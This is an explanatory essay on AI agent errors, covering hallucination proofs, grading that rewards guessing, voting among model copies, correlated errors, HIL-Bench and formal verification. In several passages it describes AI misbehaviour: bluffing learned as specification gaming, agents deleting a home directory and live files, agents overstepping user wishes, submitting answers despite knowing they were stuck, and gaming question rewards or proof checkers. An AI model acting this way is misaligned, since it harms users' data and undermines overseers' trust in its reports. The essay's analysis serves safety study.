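The best-known proofs about AI errors concern *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements produced by a language model, and don't account for ambiguity. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) assesses each response against the prompt alone. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The paper's definition of an error doesn't cover this, so misunderstandings are additional to the errors in its theorems.

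### Facts that a model has never seen

Some questions have one clear answer that is missing from the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that this makes a certain rate of hallucination unavoidable for some models. The result applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents.

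The collection might contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 800 about well-known people whose birthdays come up repeatedly and 200 about people whose birthdays appear only once. Under a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new is the share of statements that appear exactly once, here 20%. If so many people turned up only once, the sample probably missed many others.

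A model that matches the statistics of the text will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text does. It cannot work these birthdays out, so it will guess, and about 364 guesses in 365 will be wrong. We should therefore expect it to hallucinate on about 20% of birthdays. These errors are about people it never saw. The 200 people it saw once, whose birthdays it may have memorised, only help to estimate how often unseen people come up.

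Kalai and Vempala considered models that generate text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays) and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in a similar sense if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the text.

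Suppose $s$ is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a billion training examples, the error rate must be at least 19%. With a million, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, and with 1,000, as in the example above, there is no guaranteed minimum. The often-quoted rule that a model will hallucinate 20% of the time if 20% of facts were seen once is an approximation for very large datasets.

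### Generating true statements and recognising them

The birthday result is a special case of a link between two tasks. Kalai and colleagues show that avoiding false statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because anyone with a calibrated model that rarely generates false statements can also use it to tell true statements from false ones. They turn the model into a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine testing the classifier on a mixture of half true statements, drawn from the training text's distribution, and half false ones picked at random. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements,

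$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{classification error}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The classifier can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice the statement's weight in the test. If it rejects true statements, a calibrated model must give the statements below the threshold about the same total probability as those true statements have in the training text. Each statement below the threshold gets at most $1/|E|$, and few of them are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones.

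The link helps explain why models rarely misspell words but often make up birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so its classification error can be close to zero, in which case the bound does not imply that it will make mistakes. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for pretrained models to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums. When models get these wrong, a better model may fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells out the word and reliably counts 1.

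Kalai and Vempala warn that their theorem does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because a model need not stay calibrated. Training after pretraining can make a model hallucinate less but also make it less calibrated, and GPT-4 did become less calibrated after such training. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

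Giving up calibration does not prevent errors if the model still makes claims it has no basis for. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the share of a model's output that lies outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. They assume that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model's new statements are nearly always false. If 10% of its output is new and at most one unseen statement in a million is true, its expected hallucination rate is almost exactly 10%. More training data does not help if the innovation rate stays the same.

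The assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum that appears in no document. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training data could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be "hallucinating" if it stated something true that Wikipedia would never include. The result is best read as a warning about arbitrary details, for which a model can rely only on memory.

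### Why tests reward guessing

A model can avoid a wrong answer by saying "I don't know", but models keep guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute much of this guessing to the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it scores better by guessing even if $p$ is tiny. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading.

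In the birthday example, guessing barely improves accuracy. A model that knows 80% of the birthdays and abstains on the rest scores 80%. If it guesses the rest, it scores about 80.05% and makes false statements on nearly 20% of the questions. A ranking by accuracy would still put the guesser first. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

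A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering is worthwhile only if its expected score is above zero:

$$p-L(1-p)>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make the threshold equal to some chosen confidence $t$, set $L/(1+L)=t$, which gives

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

When a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a 3-point penalty above 75%, and a 9-point penalty above 90%. The same rule applies to actions. If a wrongful deletion does 10,000 times as much harm as a successful cleanup does good, an agent should delete only when it is more than 99.99% sure.

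In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the question, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the required confidence was higher. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 0.05 points per question when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Stating the rule gives a model a confidence threshold for answering, but doesn't ensure that its confidence is justified.

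When a user asks for a birthday only if the model knows it, a wrong guess may not be an honest mistake. The model's lack of information suggests that it is, but the same wrong date could have different causes. The model may have been trying to follow the instruction but overestimated its chance of being right. Or training may have taught it to bluff because bluffs sometimes score points, which would be a form of specification gaming.

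### Truths built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, that no computer program can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and they count any other output as a hallucination. They then list all the models of some kind, at every stage of their training, alongside all possible questions. The proof uses *diagonalisation*, which constructs a set of correct answers that contradicts each model somewhere. For yes-or-no questions, the construction could begin like this:

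| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answer to each question is the opposite of the answer in bold, so Model 1 is wrong about Question 1, Model 2 about Question 2, and so on. If answers can be any text, Xu and colleagues can make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of every model listed so far. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

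The argument is valid, but it constructs the truth after the models have answered. It shows that no model on the list would be right in every possible world, not that every model is wrong in ours. The constructed truth is computable, so some program that is not on the list gets every answer right. If the truth is fixed in advance, for example by the rules of addition, a short program can answer every question. The argument also fails if the length of the questions is limited, because there would be finitely many questions and a large enough table could hold all the answers. In practice, nobody could fill in such a table for every question people might ask, because nobody knows all the answers.

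A model that learns only from examples may extrapolate wrongly, because a finite set of questions and answers does not determine the answers to other questions. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem about individual models does not apply to models that get information in other ways, such as from a database. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

Some later work keeps the strong reading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar proof that any model will hallucinate on some questions, however large or well trained it is. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. The paper fairly counts silence or a refusal as failing the task, but a model that refuses has not said anything false.

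Being wrong about infinitely many questions also need not matter much. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single set of acceptable answers makes every language model wrong about infinitely many questions, but it also claims that these errors can be made very rare. For example, suppose users ask question number $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. A model that is wrong about every question after the 30th is wrong about infinitely many, but users will see an error only about once in a billion questions.

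Limits on computing time are more relevant to real systems. Xu and colleagues point out that a model cannot quickly list every string of $n$ characters made from two symbols, because there are $2^n$ of them, which is more than $10^{30}$ when $n = 100$. No amount of training will let a model write them all out, but it can easily learn to say that the list is too long.

### Why no program can check every other program

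Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far a company can avoid the problem by checking an agent's programs before they run. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

Suppose the company had a perfect checker for whether a program will ever delete the home directory. For any program $P$, it could write a new program that runs $P$ in isolation and then deletes the home directory. The new program deletes the directory if and only if $P$ eventually stops. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite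 of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

The theorem is about a checker that must give the right verdict on every program. The company doesn't need such a checker, because it can refuse to run any program that its own checker cannot verify, though this will exclude some safe programs. It can also require each program to come with a proof of safety, which may be hard to find but can be checked mechanically, step by step. A cleanup tool that compares every path with a single permitted folder before deleting anything may be simple enough to prove safe, although no algorithm could decide whether each possible cleanup tool is safe.

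A proof covers only what its assumptions describe. In the case of the 614 junctions, someone could have proved that a cleanup program deleted only files inside the test environment by assuming that every folder there was ordinary. The proof would have been correct, but the developer would still have lost his live files.

### What abstention costs

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, explains that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. People often confuse the claim that no system can answer every question correctly with the claim that no system can avoid stating falsehoods.

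*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) works out part of the tradeoff between answering and avoiding errors for questions in mathematics. If a program must answer yes or no to every question of a sufficiently rich kind, such as whether a given program ever stops, it will get some wrong. If it may abstain, it can avoid errors by answering nothing, so the interesting question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong.

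Suppose a consistent mathematical theory includes ordinary arithmetic. A program that always responds and is never wrong must abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or disprove. The program could settle any one of these statements by searching through every possible proof, but on a statement that the theory can neither prove nor disprove, the search would never end. To be sure of always responding, the program needs a rule for when to give up, and any such rule will sometimes stop the search too early. Imamura makes this exact by showing that if a program always responded, and said yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, its "yes" answers would separate two sets that logicians have proved no program can separate.

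This limit does not apply to some areas of mathematics. In Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, an algorithm can decide every statement. But as Xu and colleagues note, the time required can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A system with a deadline would still have to abstain on some long ones.

Imamura's result is about the worst case and gives no estimate of how often a real system would have to abstain. In most uses, these logical limits probably leave far fewer questions unanswered than missing facts do. In the birthday example, a model that never guesses leaves 20% of questions unanswered because the facts were not in its training data.

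Abstention also works only if the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The agent that emptied the 614 junctions would have benefited from permission to stop and ask only if something had made it doubt what they were. An agent cannot always abstain safely once it has started to act. If it stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave the user with two incomplete copies.

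## How the remaining errors can be reduced

Most of the errors AI agents make today are avoidable. The easiest way to catch them is to run the agent again and compare the answers, so engineers usually try this before methods that require a person's time or a mathematical proof.

### Small steps and repeated votes

Comparing answers works much better on small steps than on whole tasks. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right, ten runs of a 1,000-step task will almost never include one without errors, let alone two that agree. But if ten copies attempt a single step, nearly all of them will get it right.

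*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six discs, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero as more discs were added.

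Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The copy received the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. Because it received no record of the moves before that, old mistakes could not make new ones more likely. Several copies worked on each move separately, and the system accepted an answer once it had $k$ more votes than any other.

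The chance that such a vote picks the right answer has a simple formula if there are only two candidates and the votes are independent. Let $p$ be the chance that a single vote is right. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote in it gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the swap multiplies the probability of the sequence by $((1-p)/p)^k$. Every winning sequence has a partner of this kind, so the odds of a right result are $p^k$ to $(1-p)^k$. The vote is certain to end eventually, which gives

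$$P(\text{right})=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

The table applies this to the 20-disc puzzle when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

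Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. A lead of 4 takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average. The number of votes rises sharply when the model is barely better than a coin toss. If each vote were right 60% of the time, the same 99% chance of a flawless run would require a lead of 46 and about 230 votes per step.

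In the actual run, the model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000. At that rate, a lead of 3 should give a run without errors 99.9% of the time. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers divided the task into steps beforehand and supplied a strategy that works. Each step has exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by checking whether answers were identical. An agent needs only a short description of the position. The researchers could also measure the model's error rate in advance, because they knew the right answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long plan, not whether they can devise one.

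Ordinary work has few of these features. A programmer who wants an agent to speed up a slow website doesn't know at the start what the steps will be. Ten agents may write ten different functions that all work, so the system can't just look for identical answers, and a model that judges whether two functions are equivalent will make mistakes too. A later step may also depend on a detail from much earlier that a fresh copy hasn't seen. Meyerson and colleagues took a first step toward handling such work by having agents divide up multiplication problems themselves and vote on the divisions. The system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but each multiplication problem still has only one right answer.

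When an agent can do irreversible damage, copies of it have to vote before any action is taken. For instance, several copies could each propose a list of files to delete, and the system would delete only the files on the winning list. This might have saved the home directory that Claude deleted after reusing a variable name, because the copies' lists would probably not have matched.

### Errors that survive a vote

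Voting fails when the copies tend to make the same mistake. One of the million steps in the Tower of Hanoi run took 18 votes to decide, far more than any other. Meyerson and colleagues print two of the wrong answers. In both, the model had read a list of discs from the wrong end, so it treated disc 14 as the top disc on a peg when the top disc was disc 2. Both answers gave the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers. If they had recorded the position in the same way, their votes would have been combined and the mistake would have been more likely to win.

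Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by discarding overly long or badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong, before counting votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused and was no longer making progress. When the system instead kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

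If the right answer gets only 40% of the votes on some step and a single wrong answer gets the rest, more voting makes the result worse. A lead of 3 selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and a lead of 4 selects it 84% of the time. Two agents with the same overall error rate can therefore benefit from voting by very different amounts. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of failing at any task, while another always fails at a certain 10% of tasks and never at the rest. Voting with a lead of 3 cuts the first agent's error rate to 0.14% but leaves the second's at 10%. Voting reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as the false belief about the 614 junctions.

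The same arithmetic applies to wrong goals. If an agent gives too much weight to finishing its task and oversteps the user's wishes in 10% of runs, the copies that don't overstep will usually outvote those that do. If certain tasks always lead it to overstep, all the copies will vote to overstep. Even when the vote prevents overstepping, it doesn't change the model's inclination to do so, which may matter more in some other task. Developers can still investigate that inclination if they keep the losing votes, because the final results alone will show an agent that almost never oversteps.

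Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps also improve safety, because an agent that sees only one step has little room to pursue a goal of its own and is easier to isolate and audit. This is plausible for agents that move discs, but in ordinary work some agent has to choose the steps, and it would need to see the whole task.

### Different programs and models also share errors

Using several different systems should help if they make different mistakes. Engineers proposed this for conventional software in the 1970s and called it *N-version programming*. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

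Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. They ran the 27 finished programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

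But the failures overlapped. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. The published counts imply that in a group of three programs chosen at random, at least two would have failed on about 37 tests in a million. The average single program failed on 702 in a million, so a majority vote among three would have been about 19 times as reliable. If the failures had been independent, at least two of the three would have failed on only about 1 test in a million.

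Some of the shared faults arose because programmers misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in mathematics but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

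The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. When supporters of the method attacked the study, the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Whether the method works has become a practical question again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started using these models to write many versions of a program from the same specification.

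Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. It was 42% among 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

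Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, because good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong if the key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same answer. When all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is at least a reason to check the key. But faulty keys probably don't explain most of the agreement, since Kim and colleagues found it in nearly every pair of models, including weak ones.

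More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other on a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify which model was best. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote selects the most common answer even when only a minority of models are right.

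Shared errors also make automatic checking less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grading model passed wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A company that uses a model to check millions of test runs should therefore have people check a sample, including runs that the model passed.

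Disagreement between systems can still be a useful alarm even if the majority is unreliable. Knight and Leveson describe two examples. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by more than a set amount, because the crew could land safely without the system. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. Neither system had to work out which program was right. If two language models give different answers in 40% of the cases where both are wrong, the same approach would catch those cases, as well as every case in which only one is wrong.

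### Acting only when confidence is high

An agent can also stop when its confidence is low. In *selective prediction*, the system gives each answer or proposed action a confidence score and goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold. The score might be a probability the model outputs, or the share of copies of the model that agree.

The benefit depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an agent would get 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong and hands the 200 with the lowest scores to a person. If those 200 include 90 of the failures, the agent will get 10 of the remaining 800 wrong, an error rate of 1.25%. If the scores are unrelated to success, the 200 will include only about 20 of the failures, and the agent's error rate will still be about 10%.

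To set the threshold, a developer needs a *calibration set*, a collection of tasks whose correct outcomes are known. If the developer fixes a threshold in advance and the agent then makes no mistakes on 300 tasks above it, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the agent's error rate above the threshold is below 1%. Trying ten thresholds on the same data and keeping the best gives weaker evidence, because one of them may look good by luck. The developer can correct for this by requiring 99.5% confidence for each threshold, but 300 tasks without a mistake then show only that the error rate is below about 1.8%.

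*Conformal risk control* is a way of choosing the threshold from the data that comes with a guarantee. Let $n$ be the number of calibration tasks, $W(\lambda)$ the number on which the agent would have taken a wrong action with threshold $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable risk. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The chance that the agent takes a wrong action on the next task is then at most $\alpha$. For example, with 999 calibration tasks and $\alpha = 1\%$, the developer can allow up to nine wrong actions on those tasks.

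If the developer also knew the outcome of the next task, they could choose the lowest threshold that allowed at most ten wrong actions among all 1,000 tasks. If the next task is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of the ten would be at most 1%. The developer doesn't know the outcome, so they assume the next action will be wrong and allow only nine wrong actions among the other 999 tasks. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one they would choose if they knew the outcome. Because a stricter threshold can't add wrong actions, the chance of one on the next task is still at most 1%.

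The proof doesn't require the model to be any good, or its confidence to be calibrated. If the scores are useless, the threshold will rise until the agent does almost nothing. But the proof assumes that the new task and the calibration tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. This assumption fails if users start giving the agent harder work once they trust it, or if someone deliberately looks for tasks that fool it. A new version of the model also needs a new calibration.

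The guarantee limits errors to 1% of all tasks, including those on which the agent stopped, so an agent that acts on only 2% of tasks and gets half of those wrong still satisfies it. The limit is also an average across all kinds of tasks. If 1% of tasks involve folders that are really links to live files, an agent could destroy files in every one of these and still meet the limit. A developer worried about a particular kind of task needs a separate calibration set for it.

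Conformal methods are practical when the acceptable error rate is 1% or 0.1%, but a company that could accept only one wiped disk in 20 million tasks would need about 20 million calibration tasks in which no disk was wiped.

### Whether agents know when to ask

Stopping is much more useful if the agent can then ask the user for what it was missing. But the agent first has to notice that something is missing, and often the gap appears only after the work has begun.

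*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half software engineering and half database queries. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, started with tasks that leading models could usually solve. Human experts then gave each task three to five "blockers", which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how quick a stop must be.

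The agents could call a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool used another language model to compare each question with a list of the blockers. If the question targeted one of them, the tool supplied the missing information, and otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without help and that at least one model usually passed when given all the information.

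Agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of blockers it asked about.

| Model | Queries solved, all information given | Queries solved, agent must ask | Blockers found in queries | Software tasks solved, all information given | Software tasks solved, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
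| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% |

(In their text, Trinh and colleagues give slightly different figures for the best model, 38% for queries and 12% for software.)

Success falls so sharply partly because missing a single blocker makes the whole task fail. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four only 14% of the time. Most blockers were also impossible to spot at the outset. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and could not look at the database, it found 11% of the blockers instead of 61%.

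An agent could find more blockers by asking about everything, but this would waste the user's time. The benchmark therefore also scores precision, the share of questions that were relevant, and combines it with recall, the share of blockers found:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds 80% of the blockers by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Claude had the highest score in the experiment, 57.5% on the database queries. On the software tasks, Claude found more blockers than the GPT models but scored lower, because only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

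The failures differed in ways that matter for telling a mistake from a wrong goal. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, which looks like an honest mistake. Claude noticed more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It may have given too much weight to finishing, or it may have lacked the skill to turn a doubt into a useful question. The classification may also contain errors.

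These results come from a test in which every task requires the agent to ask questions, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work, where many requests are clear. A real colleague might answer a vague question that the tool would reject. The four models tested are no longer the newest.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 test tasks in each field. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The test was small, but this transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than which details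 tend to be missing from database queries.

Rewarding questions creates a new measure that a system could game. An agent might ask about a detail it could have looked up, because a relevant question earns a reward either way. Asking helps most when the agent is trying to learn the answer, but an agent with a wrong goal might choose not to ask because it understands that the user would object.

### Proving that a failure cannot happen

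A proof can rule out a failure without relying on the agent to notice it. Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, whose language is precise enough for a small program to check every step. The program applies the same checks whether a person or a model wrote the proof. If a model gets 99 proofs out of 100 wrong, the checker will reject those 99 and accept the correct one, so the model's errors waste time but don't produce false theorems.

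The same approach works for software. A programmer can write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input. Proofs become harder as systems grow, so chip designers, for example, prove that a division circuit is correct but test the whole chip with many simulated runs.

The checker guarantees only that the program meets the specification, which may not capture what people meant. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, so the programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, an agent forbidden to delete files outside a certain folder could still overwrite them with zeros. An honest agent might do this by accident, but one trained to produce programs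 that pass the checker might learn to look for such gaps, a form of specification gaming that the proof would not prevent.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

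Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that the most powerful AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

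The world model can be incomplete, but it should err on the side of caution. With the 614 junctions, a cautious model would have treated every folder as a possible link to live files until the agent had checked it. The verifier then could not have proved that emptying the folders was safe, and the agent would have had to stop. This caution makes the agent abstain where it would otherwise act on a false belief, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

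Even a cautious world model may leave something out. Let $\delta$ be the chance of harm that the verifier calculates, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm})\le\delta+\varepsilon$$

If the verifier shows that harm has a probability of at most one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model has left out something important, the limit on the overall probability of harm is still about 1%. Making $\delta$ smaller barely lowers this limit. The remaining error lies in the specification and the world model, and proof alone cannot remove it.

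### Whether such proofs can reach the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that $\varepsilon$ will stay large for the dangers that matter most. His main example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

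Makers of driverless cars have strong reasons to want to prove that their cars won't crash, and they have spent heavily on safety. They use formal methods to check parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that if proofs about physical behaviour were practical, someone would already be selling them.

He also objects that some dangers are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, a verifier would need to predict its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed information about the body's initial state, which nobody knows how to collect.

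One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one his opponents had made. They had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating the human body. The objection is fair, but a narrower guarantee protects against less. A machine that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list might still make a dangerous one that isn't on it.

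Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, replied to Dickson in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but argued that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. He expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. His aim was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, not to prove that a neural network would always behave well. An untrusted AI could propose a design with a proof that the design meets certain requirements, and people would use it only if a trusted checker accepted the proof.

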